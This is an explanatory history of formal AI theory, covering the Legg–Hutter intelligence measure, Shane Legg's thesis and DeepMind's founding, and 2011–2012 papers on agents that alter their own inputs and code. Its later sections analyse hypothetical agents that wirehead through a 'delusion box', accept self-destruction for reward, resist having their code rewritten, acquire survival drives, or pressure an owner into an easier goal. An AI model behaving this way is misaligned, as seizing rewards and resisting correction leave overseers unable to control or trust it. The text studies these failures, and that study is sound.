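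More exploration would help. In 2013 Tor Lattimore defined an agent called BayesExp, which explores enough that its average performance approaches the best still possible, whatever machine defines its prior. This standard is weak, because an agent that falls into an inescapable trap meets it by doing as well as possible inside the trap. BayesExp also has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

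### Turning the definition into a test

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although they can check only for particular ones. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

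José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe wanted a test that people could use. In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), they pointed out that sampling environments according to the formula's weights would repeatedly produce the same trivial ones. They estimated that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits have about 95% of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost completely on those below that limit. An agent that solved everything up to 20 bits and nothing beyond could score higher than one that did reasonably well everywhere.

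Hibbard had asked whether the measure should instead give more weight to environments generated by longer programs. He argued that short programs deserve more weight as explanations, because simpler explanations are better. But the environments in an intelligence test are problems for the agent to solve, and longer programs can generate harder ones. Favoring short programs makes sense if the aim is to reward agents for expecting simple patterns, but it makes the measure a poor test of how agents cope with complicated situations.

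Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argued that choosing longer programs would not be enough. The difficult part of a complicated environment may only be reachable through one sequence of actions. If that sequence is 20 choices between two actions, an agent acting at random has about one chance in a million of finding it, and otherwise the environment seems simple. Other environments give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they cannot distinguish between agents.

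Their alternative admits only environments in which the agent can always affect its total reward within a set number of steps. This excludes heaven and hell but allows mistakes that permanently reduce what the agent can earn. Each trial has a limited number of interactions. The complexity of an environment is its program length plus the logarithm of its slowest response time, so a short program that takes extremely long to respond no longer counts as simple. The test adapts to the examinee's level, and the tester can stop it at any time and still get a rough score.

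Legg stayed closer to the original formula in a test he developed with Joel Veness. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they generated random environments in BF, a minimal programming language, and averaged each agent's rewards. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the language made no qualitative difference. They accepted Hibbard's point that bad machines exist, but took some comfort in BF being the first and only one they had tried. This is modest evidence that simple machines rank agents sensibly when the order is already fairly clear, but it leaves open how to compare agents whose order is unknown.

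### What the measure adds to arguments about AI risk

The idea that a machine could be dangerous because it is very intelligent requires that a machine can be intelligent without resembling a person. The Legg–Hutter measure defines intelligence this way. It depends only on an agent's actions and rewards, not on how the agent works inside. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a person following written rules could answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Legg and Hutter answered that understanding matters only if it improves performance, and they treated consciousness and emotion the same way.

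Under this definition, a machine's lack of feeling is no reason to think it cannot outwit people. But the definition also counts a table of prepared answers too large to build as intelligent if it performs well. It therefore shows that an intelligent machine need not be like a person, but not that anyone can build one.

The measure also has no special point at human level. Its scale runs from agents that do badly on purpose up to AIXI, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI. No computable agent can equal AIXI's score, but Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can come arbitrarily close. Their proof uses a table that stores AIXI's actions for the first k cycles, with k large enough that later rewards barely affect the score. With four possible percepts per cycle, a table for 50 cycles would need about 10^30 entries,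 which is too many for anyone to build.

A higher Υ score does not necessarily mean more power over the real world. If the shortest description of a world like ours took 200 bits, that world would have a weight of 2^(−200), and an agent could fail in it completely with no noticeable effect on its score. An argument that a high-scoring agent is dangerous must also assume that its skills extend to complicated environments such as ours. This would be true of most intelligent agents one can imagine, but a high Υ does not guarantee it.

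The claim that intelligence is separate from goals matters most to the case that AI poses a risk. When Yudkowsky warned Goertzel and Hibbard, he assumed that an AI could become very capable without coming to want what people want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, seems to support this thesis.

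The formula supports this idea much less than the verbal definition does, because it has no term for a goal of the agent's own. Legg and Hutter write that the goal is "implicitly defined by the environment", which determines when the agent receives reward. In a narrow sense every agent has the same goal, to maximise reward. That goal is flexible only in that different environments reward different things.

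Suppose one environment rewards sorting red balls into a box and another, equally complex, rewards sorting blue ones. An agent that seeks reward learns which colour is rewarded and scores 0.9 in each. An agent that cares only about red balls scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The reward seeker has the higher total, 1.8 against 1 before weighting. Yet the other agent might be just as good at learning and planning, and might know that sorting blue balls is rewarded in the second environment. In that case, the measure rates it as less intelligent only because it has a different goal.

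Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that minimises expected reward. Minimising reward is exactly as hard as maximising it, because subtracting every reward from 1 turns one task into the other. The twin predicts and plans as well as AIXI, but it gets the lowest Legg–Hutter score of any agent.

The measure therefore shows at most that a high-scoring agent can carry out many different tasks when rewarded for them, not that a capable agent can have any goal. AIXI's equation offers better support for Bostrom's thesis. One can replace its sum of rewards with another function of the agent's history and leave the prediction and planning unchanged. This gives an ideal agent for each such goal but does not show which goals a real system would acquire in training.

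Rewarding an agent for a task also does not make the task its goal. Replying to a critic, Legg and Hutter remarked that their framework would become meaningless if an agent had complete control over its rewards, since the perfect agent would give itself the maximum. They thought a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, but they made this system part of the environment for simplicity. An agent that gains control of its reward signal by acting on the environment therefore scores at least as well as one that earns the same rewards by doing the task.

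## Shane Legg's path from Lugano to DeepMind (2003 to 2014)

Legg had studied Solomonoff's theory before AIXI existed. He grew up in New Zealand and wrote a master's thesis called *Solomonoff Induction* at the University of Auckland in the 1990s. People who worried about AI later read it. In 2011, a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had founded, was trying to check one of Yudkowsky's arguments about universal prediction. In a post titled *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, the contributor recommended the thesis for technical details that an intuitive understanding misses.

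After Auckland, Legg worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, according to Upcoming (2009), an events website that listed one of his talks. He returned to university in 2003 as Hutter's doctoral student and did almost all the research for his thesis at IDSIA. Legg defended it in Lugano on 17 June 2008, with Hutter and Schmidhuber among the five examiners.

### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

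Much of the thesis explains AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure. Legg also classified the environments that AI researchers study and identified those in which a universal agent can learn to act optimally. For one of these classes, he gave a long proof that Hutter had left as an exercise in his book.

Legg's most original results concern programs meant to approximate Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor. Each program reads the bits so far and guesses the next one, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed these programs unlimited time, memory and data, so the limits he found apply however fast the computer is.

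No predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any predictor p, one can define a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what p predicts. If p first predicts 0, the sequence starts with 1. If p then predicts 1, the next bit is 0. A short program can generate this sequence by running p and flipping its output, so the sequence is more complex than p by at most a small constant. Predictors that give probabilities have the same problem, because the program can always choose the bit to which p assigns the lower probability.

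This leads to a limit on simple predictors. Suppose p can learn every sequence with a complexity of at most n bits. The sequence that defeats p must then have a complexity of more than n bits. Since that sequence is at most c bits more complex than p,

K(p) > n − c.

For example, if n is a million and c is 100, p must have a complexity of more than 999,900 bits. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly more complex than n bits is enough. This predictor stores the number of programs of up to n bits that generate infinite sequences. It then runs all programs up to that length until this many have produced enough output, and copies the next bit from one whose output matches the data.

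The theorem limits how general a simple predictor can be, but a simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. If a random string of a million bits repeats forever, a short program that looks for repetition will eventually predict it perfectly.

### Predictors that nobody can prove to be powerful

Legg's other main theorem is that, beyond some value of n, nobody can prove that any particular program learns every sequence of up to n bits, although such programs exist. The proof is similar to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

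1. Choose a consistent formal system and a large n, and suppose the system contains a proof that some program learns all these sequences.
2. Write a search program that goes through every proof in the system, stops at the first one of this kind and outputs the predictor it describes.
3. The search program needs only the rules of the system, some fixed code and the number n. If the rules and code take 1,000 bits and n is a million, the total is about 1,030 bits.
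4. The search program is therefore a description of the predictor in about 1,030 bits. But the previous theorem says that such a predictor has no description much shorter than a million bits, so the supposed proof cannot exist.

Legg estimated that, with reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine, this happens once n reaches about 1,000. That is only 125 bytes, much shorter than most software. The complexity theorem is therefore not a serious obstacle to building a predictor, but it does rule out a computable method as short and general as Solomonoff's definition. The theorem on proofs is more restrictive, though one could still prove that a program learns some narrower class of sequences, or test it.

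The problematic sequences are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn any sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2^n steps to generate, for all large enough n. But this predictor is too slow to be practical, since after 100 bits of data it may have to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each. The practical problem is to find a method that works quickly on the sequences people care about.

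Legg also applied his conclusions to reinforcement learning, because an agent has to predict the rewards its actions will bring. He concluded that at some point work on very general predictors "must become mainly an experimental endeavour", because the theory would be too complex to analyse. This is a problem for any plan to build a powerful AI by proof alone. It does not rule out the Gödel machine, which has to prove only that a rewrite brings more reward, not that the new program can learn every sequence of a given complexity.

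The thesis also contains an algorithm that ordinary computers can run. Legg says it came from another attempt to scale AIXI down, though its equations hardly resemble AIXI's. It is a form of temporal difference learning, a standard way to estimate how much reward will follow from each state. Suppose the estimate for a state is 4, and the agent receives a reward of 1 as it moves to a state whose estimate is 5. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, the value of the first state calculated from this step is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward 5.5, from 4 to 4.15.

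The designer normally has to choose the learning rate, but Legg found a formula in Hutter's handwritten notes that sets it separately for each change of state. He checked the derivation, programmed the method and found that it outperformed the standard algorithm in several experiments.

### "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?"

In the last chapter, Legg considered whether machines could become more intelligent than people. He saw no reason to think the brain was close to the limit of intelligence. The brain weighs about 1.4 kg and uses 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts. A wire on a chip carried signals about 4 million times as fast as a nerve fibre.

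Legg discussed several ways to build such a machine, including a practical version of AIXI, a simulation of the brain and artificial evolution. Artificial evolution could use something like the Legg–Hutter measure to select which programs survive. A rough estimate put the brain's computing capacity at 10^16 operations per second, about ten times that of the fastest supercomputer in 2008. Legg expected that if this estimate was 100 times too low, a powerful enough computer would be ten years away. He did not claim to know whether any of these approaches would work.

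In the chapter's final section, "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?", Legg argues that nobody can be sure that every approach will fail, and that the consequences of success would be immense. This argument does not depend on superintelligence being likely. He quotes the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". People dominate other species through intelligence rather than strength, so Legg finds it hard to imagine what would happen if machines became much more intelligent than people.

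High stakes alone do not justify starting work early, since people might do it better once they know what the machines look like. Legg argues for starting early because ethical questions take a long time to settle. People debated racial and gender equality for centuries, and many still reject them. If researchers wait until intelligent machines seem imminent, he argues, they will not have time to think the issues through. He concludes that even a small probability of superintelligence in the foreseeable future is enough reason to start serious work now. This is a good argument for studying the subject, but it does not show which kinds of study would help.

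Legg says much less about how a machine might cause harm. He writes that it could bring unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario", and that "power amplifies intention". The second remark applies equally to a person misusing a machine and to a machine with harmful goals of its own. The section does not mention that AIXI might seize control of its rewards, although Hutter had discussed this in his book three years earlier. In an earlier chapter, Legg even calls it "probably a good idea" that the agent maximises the reward signal it receives, because people want to decide its main objective. Dai had criticised this arrangement in 2002.

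Legg's account of why AI safety mattered relied mostly on people outside Lugano. Those he names as having warned about advanced AI include Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy, the astronomer Martin Rees and Bostrom. He describes the Singularity Institute as perhaps the leading organisation in the field and mentions Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, but notes that none of it had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The Institute listed one of Hutter's papers among its core readings, and Nick Hay, a doctoral candidate associated with it, was examining whether AIXI could help researchers study the safety of intelligent machines. Legg hoped that his own introduction to AIXI would encourage others to do the same, so by 2008 a researcher in Lugano was explicitly recommending the theory as a tool for safety research.

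### From neuroscience to a company

Legg next moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. He had argued in his thesis that the brain might offer a shortcut to AI. The neocortex, the part responsible for vision, language and planning, has much the same layered structure throughout. When researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the region that normally handles sound, that region learned to process them. Legg took such results as evidence that a single learning mechanism might explain much of human intelligence.

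In October 2009, Upcoming advertised a talk in which Legg would discuss AIXI, a computable approximation of it, what the brain could teach AI researchers, and whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. That year, at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer who had wanted to build AI since his teens. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine* (2026) about Hassabis and DeepMind, said at a Council on Foreign Relations book launch that Hassabis had once turned down the equivalent of more than a million dollars to stay at a games company and had studied computer science at Cambridge instead.

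Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task people can. Few investors were interested. That August, Hassabis gave a talk beside San Francisco Bay on different ways to build AGI, according to JPT's *DeepMind and Google*. He also hoped to win over Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Legg's thesis lists Thiel among the speakers at the Singularity Institute's 2007 conference.

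Accounts of Hassabis's first meeting with Thiel differ. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced them, and describes a party at Thiel's house where Hassabis noticed a chessboard. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and knew that Thiel loved chess. In Mallaby's version, they met at the Singularity Summit, where Hassabis talked about the balance between bishop and knight and saved his business proposal for the next day. In both accounts, Thiel came to DeepMind through the Singularity Institute's circle.

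DeepMind raised £2 million, of which Thiel provided £1.4 million, according to *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* (2019). Mallaby says that Thiel got half the company. Thiel was not investing out of fear of AI; at the 2009 Singularity Summit, he had said he worried more that the Singularity would take too long than that robots would rebel. The Institute's contacts helped start a company that would try to build the kind of machine Yudkowsky was warning about.

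Later investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funded work on AI risk. In a comment on the LessWrong post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund had joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Another investor, Elon Musk, had told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars to protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines could follow people there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had not thought of that danger, and he invested to be closer to the technology.

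### What DeepMind took from Lugano

Several of Legg's colleagues from IDSIA also worked at DeepMind. Daan Wierstra and Tom Schaul had belonged to the reading group that checked drafts of his thesis, and he also thanked Alex Graves. Wierstra and Graves co-wrote, with five others, DeepMind's 2013 paper on a program that learned to play Atari video games. Schaul later led research on which past experiences such a program should learn from again. Legg became chief scientist, and his responsibilities included recruitment and safety research.

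DeepMind's Atari program received images from the screen and learned from changes in the score. A neural network estimated the future reward for each possible joystick movement and adjusted its estimates with a form of temporal difference learning. The same design worked for several games without anyone programming in their rules. This is close to the Lugano idea of an agent that learns to achieve goals in many environments.

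But the Atari program was not a version of AIXI. It did not consider every program that might have produced the images, weight those programs by length, or plan through all possible futures. It explored by making a random move from time to time, whereas AIXI decides whether to explore by calculating the value of what it might learn. It also used an ordinary learning rate instead of the formula from Legg's thesis.

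It is harder to say how much of DeepMind's general approach came from Lugano. Reinforcement learning was much older than AIXI, and Legg traces the first explicit temporal difference rule to 1977. Google DeepMind says its early work combined machine learning, neuroscience, engineering, mathematics and other fields. Hassabis already wanted to build general AI, but Legg brought a formal definition of what a general agent should do. He also brought a concern with safety, though Metz and colleagues report that all three founders had a connection to Yudkowsky.

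### The sale to Google

According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Hassabis disliked spending so much time on fundraising. Large technology companies had begun to compete for researchers, and Google paid $44 million to hire the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. Hassabis had told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, partly to keep its technology from becoming dangerous, but he decided he had to sell.

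The founders set two conditions for a buyer. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI the company developed. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered more money than Google but would not accept the conditions. This suggests that the founders took the conditions seriously, though Hassabis had another reason to prefer Google. Mallaby says that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, seemed just as excited about augmented reality and 3-D printing as about AI, and Hassabis doubted his commitment to AI. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis told him he did not have enough computing power.

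Google bought the company in early 2014 for about $650 million. The conditions of the sale limited how the technology could be used and who would supervise it. They included no method for making a capable agent safe, and a board could not solve the problem Dai had raised of how to judge a system more intelligent than its judges. The board first met on 14 August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk no longer had a stake in DeepMind, and later that year he helped found a rival, OpenAI.

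## Agents that can alter their own inputs and code (2011 and 2012)

Dai, Yudkowsky and Hutter had discussed whether AIXI would seize control of its rewards, but only in words. Mark Ring, at IDSIA, and Laurent Orseau, at AgroParisTech in Paris, took up the problem in two papers for the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI-11). The papers won that year's Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) restates the problem in AIXI's mathematics and extends it to three other kinds of agent. The companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, deals with agents that can rewrite their own code.

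Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" and supported them with "arguments". They gave proofs where they could but did not claim the rigour of theorems.

### Four agents that differ in what they value

AIXI adds up future rewards. Ring and Orseau replaced the reward with a utility u(h), which can depend on the whole history h of actions and observations. An agent deciding in cycle t gives a history of k cycles the value

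v(h) = w(t, k) × u(h) + max_a v(ha).

Here w(t, k) is the weight the agent gives to utility in cycle k, and ha is the history h followed by the action a. The agent finds v(ha) by averaging over the possible next observations, using its prior ρ. The four agents plan the same way and differ only in u and w.

| Agent | Utility | Cycles that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next m cycles, equally |
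| Goal-seeking | 1 in the cycle when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All future cycles, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m cycles, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | A single cycle, m cycles ahead |

AIXI is the reward-seeking agent with the Solomonoff prior. The knowledge-seeking agent minimises ρ(h), the total weight of all the programs that fit the history, so it tries to rule out as many explanations of the world as possible.

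For example, suppose the agent can do one of three experiments, and the programs that still fit its observations have a total weight of 1. The agent is certain how the first experiment will turn out, so it would rule out nothing. The second has two possible results with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and would leave an average weight of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The third has two equally likely results and would leave 0.5. The agent chooses the third, whose result it is least able to predict.

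### The delusion box

Designers often reward something slightly different from what they want. In Ring and Orseau's example, designers want a robot to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. It soon learns to drive in circles. Ring and Orseau expected an intelligent agent to find a more general shortcut, which is to change the information that reaches it.

They modelled this shortcut as a delusion box, which sits between the agent and an inner environment that represents the real world. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the inner environment's observation, and the agent receives the result. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. A robot uses a delusion box when it holds a picture of a clean room in front of its camera or reprograms the hardware that delivers its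 rewards.

The agent does not know in advance whether the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it can expect per cycle without using the box. If the box exists, the reward-seeking agent can program it to show a reward of 1 in every cycle. Trying to use the box is therefore worth at least P per cycle, even if the agent earns nothing when there is no box.

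If the agent does not use the box, it earns r̄ in a world that has one. In a world without one, it earns at most 1. Not using the box is therefore worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1. The agent prefers the box once

P > P × r̄ + 1 − P, which means P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is two thirds when r̄ = 0.5 and about 0.91 when r̄ = 0.9, because an agent that already does well has less to gain.

Ring and Orseau say the agent uses the box "no later than" this point because their calculation gives the alternative its highest possible value. If the agent also expected an average of 0.5 in a world without a box, it would switch at P = 0.5. They assume the agent has explored enough for P to become as high as the argument requires. An agent that stopped exploring early might never find the box.

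The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because its goal concerns only what it observes. Suppose the goal is to see the view from a mountaintop. The climb takes ten cycles, and the box can show the view after three. Each cycle of delay halves the value of success, so the box is worth at least P × 2^(−3) and the climb at most 2^(−10). The agent uses the box if P is above 2^(−7), or 1 in 128, which is far below the reward-seeking agent's threshold.

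The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. Each prediction error rules out at least half the weight of the programs that fit the data, so the agent makes roughly as many errors learning an environment as there are bits in its description. Suppose the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 2^(−20). The agent becomes convinced that a box exists after about 20 errors, but would need about 1,000 to learn the true environment. It therefore stops learning about the world and programs the box to output, say, an endless string of zeros.

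The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, has a reason to keep observing the real world. It already knows what its own program will make the box show, so its output rules out nothing. In the same example, false observations cannot reduce the remaining weight below 2^(−20), while real ones can reduce it towards 2^(−1000).

This last argument is more limited than the other three. It covers an ideal version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and shows only that this version will not use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau expected a learning agent to behave similarly. Hibbard (2014) also mentions the condition that the box cannot generate truly random observations. A box that tossed fair coins would halve the remaining weight with every bit, faster than any partly predictable world could, so a knowledge-seeking agent might watch coin tosses indefinitely.

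The delusion box models wireheading, in which an agent gets high reward by seizing or altering the reward signal. The term "wireheading" comes from 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a bar to send an electric current into the reward centre of their own brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the box a precise analogy for wireheading in reward-seeking agents and a natural way to extend the idea to agents with no reward signal.

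Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still see the world accurately and make plans, because it needs to falsify only its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also have to replace their other observations, so they can no longer see the world.

### The simpleton gambit

In the companion paper, the agent can rewrite its own code, and the environment can read that code but not change it. Orseau and Ring used this setup for a thought experiment they called the simpleton gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent gets the most reward only by turning itself into a program that always takes the same default action.

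A reward-seeking agent that looks 100 cycles ahead and earns 0.6 per cycle will agree to become a simpleton if the environment then gives it 1 per cycle. Accepting brings a total reward of 100, and refusing brings 60. The agent values its intelligence only as a means to reward. For the same reason, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine deletes most of its software when the best policy is to repeat a single action.

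The offer may be false, in which case the agent earns nothing and can no longer change its mind. With the numbers above, the agent should accept whenever it gives the offer more than a 60% chance of being real.

The other agents' responses follow from their utility functions. A goal-seeking agent should accept if becoming a simpleton is the fastest way for its goal to be achieved. A knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box but could accept this change, because the environment could offer it a stream of highly informative observations in return. The prediction-seeking agent's choice depends on whether anything still makes predictions on its behalf after the change. An agent that valued keeping its original code would always refuse.

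### When the environment can rewrite the agent

The agents in the first half of the delusion paper are immortal, so they risk nothing by using the box. In the second half, Ring and Orseau let the environment both read and write the agent's code. The inner environment stores the code, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, a program for the box and a new version of its own code. The environment then returns an observation and the code that will run next, which may differ from the version the agent proposed. An agent counts as dead when a program that no longer pursues its utility function replaces it.

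For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in every cycle in which its code is the original and 0 in every other cycle. The agent has some reason to explore, since knowing about dangers helps it avoid them, but it may stop too early. Suppose it suspects that a certain action would delete its code for one cycle. It already gets the maximum utility, and trying the action might lose it a cycle's worth, so beyond a certain level of suspicion it never tries the action again and never finds out if the danger has passed.

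They then argue that the best possible reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent. The argument compares their utilities.

1. The code can be only the original or a simpleton that makes the box output a reward of 0.
2. While the original code runs, the best policy is to set the reward to 1 in every cycle.
3. If the simpleton's code runs, the reward is 0.
4. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is the original, which is also when the survival agent has a utility of 1.
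5. Both agents plan over the same number of cycles, so they choose the same actions.

Hutter had suggested that AIXI's interest in survival would discourage it from hacking its rewards. In Ring and Orseau's case, the agent hacks its reward first and then has only survival left to achieve.

This can make the agent more defensive than an honest one. A robot rewarded for cleaning loses some reward whenever it stops cleaning to guard its code. Once the box shows a reward of 1 in every cycle, the agent's actions in the real world affect its reward only by changing the chance that its code is rewritten. If constant work can reduce that chance from two in a million to one in a million, the agent should do it, because the work doesn't reduce its reward.

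The argument has several special assumptions. The agent already knows its environment perfectly. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect that a learning agent would come to behave the same way, but they don't prove it. The agent must also be able to falsify its reward without losing any information it needs to detect threats. The most important assumption is that only two programs are possible. If a third program also set the reward to 1 in every cycle, the survival agent would resist being replaced by it, but the reward-seeking agent would have no reason to. The reward-seeking agent therefore protects its code only because a rewrite would end its stream of reward.

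The result supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, that an agent which controls its own reward still has a reason to stop people from taking that control back. It does not show that the agent would attack anyone. Ring and Orseau list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating with the environment as ways an agent could reach a safe state, and the method it would use depends on its circumstances.

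Agents that have to blind themselves to use the box face a harder choice if they can die. A goal-seeking agent may look for a safe place before using the box, or it may pursue its goal without the box. A prediction-seeking agent can watch for danger only by accepting observations it may fail to predict, and it loses utility each time it fails.

The knowledge-seeking agent also has to stay alive to keep learning, which makes it more cautious, but survival alone does not achieve its goal. Ring and Orseau showed this with a related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent can be surprised only if it keeps its original code, but keeping the code does not guarantee a surprise in every cycle. They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence.

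That recommendation goes well beyond the result. The knowledge-seeking agent behaves as designed because its designers asked only for knowledge, which is rarely all that people want from a machine. The agent's utility function does not refer to human welfare, so the agent values an experiment that hurts people as much as an equally informative harmless one. Hibbard (2014) similarly objects that such agents may still take harmful actions as a means to their ends. He wanted a way to avoid self-delusion that would also work for agents with other goals.

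Orseau and Ring next studied agents whose memory can also be changed. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) shows that in some environments only an agent that acts at random can be optimal. Suppose an agent has to go left and then right to leave a maze, and the environment erases its memory after each move. An agent that always does the same thing in the same state of memory never gets out, but one that tosses a coin for each move succeeds on a quarter of its attempts. Orseau and Ring also found that even infinite computing power does not make it easy to guarantee that a memory is trustworthy. A second 2012 paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, moves the agent's computation into the environment as well.

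### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had reached a similar conclusion about survival without using AIXI. In a talk at the first AGI conference, held in Memphis in March 2008, he asked the audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess (transcribed in Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). A robot that is switched off plays no more games, so a capable robot will try to prevent this. It will also try to get more computers and other resources, because they help with almost any goal. Omohundro said that unless its designers are very careful, it will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

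Omohundro argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would acquire these "drives", whatever its goal and however it worked. He started from a theorem in economics that an agent can be exploited if its choices do not maximise the expected value of some utility function. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can waste all its resources travelling in circles. A self-improving AI would find and remove such faults.

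Omohundro argued that an agent would also protect its utility function, since a changed function would lead it to act against its present goals. He allowed three exceptions. The first is an agent whose goal refers to the contents of its own utility function. The second is an agent whose utility function takes up so much memory that deleting an unused part is worthwhile. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is an agent that makes itself value revenge so that others will believe its threats. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt and three co-authors showed formally that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates what the modifications will do and judges the results by its current utility function.

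Omohundro's argument covers many more systems than Ring and Orseau's, and it does not require the agent to take control of its reward. His robot tries to survive so that it can play chess in the future. But his argument is informal, and the simpleton gambit shows that it has a further exception. A robot that cared only about the amount of good chess played would value survival only as a means to that end, so it would accept destruction if someone credibly promised to play far more good chess afterward than it ever could.

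The argument still met strong resistance. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls listeners standing up at his lectures, red in the face. He had expected them to agree there was an issue and start working on safe designs.

Omohundro was less worried about wireheading. A chess robot whose goal is to maximize the number in its register of wins can simply change the number, but doing so achieves nothing if its goal is to win games in the outside world. He therefore proposed defining the goal in terms of the world, but he did not explain how to do this for an agent that has to learn what the world contains. Two proposals from 2011 addressed how to give such an agent its goal.

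### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey was also on the programme at AGI-11. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that a reward-seeking agent would change its environment to get reward without doing what its designers intended. He proposed giving the agent uncertainty about its goal. It starts with several possible utility functions and a rule for changing their probabilities as it learns more. The value of an action a is then

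Σ_h P(h | a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h).

The first sum covers every future history h that could follow the action. For each history, the second sum averages the utility functions U, weighting each by its probability given that history.

Suppose a gardening robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tulips or roses. The right flowers have a utility of 1 and the wrong ones 0. Planting tulips at once has an expected utility of 0.5. If asking first reduces utility by 0.1, and the robot plants whichever flowers the owner names, the expected utility is 0.9. The robot asks because the answer helps it achieve whatever the true goal is. A reward-seeking agent values the answer only as evidence of what will bring reward.

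The robot's behaviour then depends on the rule for updating P(U | h). Suppose tulips grow badly, so an owner who wants tulips gets a utility of only 0.6 from a tulip garden. Ignoring any loss of utility from asking, the robot can expect an average of 0.8 if the owner answers honestly. If it can pester the owner into saying "roses", and its rule treats that answer as sincere, it can expect 1. Under a better rule, the probabilities would stay at one half each because the history shows that the answer was forced. Planting roses would then be worth only 0.5, so the robot would have no reason to pester the owner. Dewey's formula permits either rule, so the designers still have to write one that the agent cannot exploit.

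In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter distinguish this failure from the one in the delusion box. An agent that directly deludes itself makes a fixed utility function appear satisfied, whereas the robot that pesters its owner shifts the evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

### Hibbard's utility on a model of the world

Bill Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky about rewarding an AI for human happiness, accepted Ring and Orseau's warning but offered another remedy. He posted *Model-based Utility Functions* in November 2011, and a journal published it in 2012. His proposed agent infers a model of the world from its history, then calculates utility from the model's state instead of from its own observations. Dai had suggested something similar in 2002.

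Hibbard explains the idea using his dogs as an example. He cannot see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are happy. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him, because he would know it was a film and it would not change his beliefs about his own dogs.

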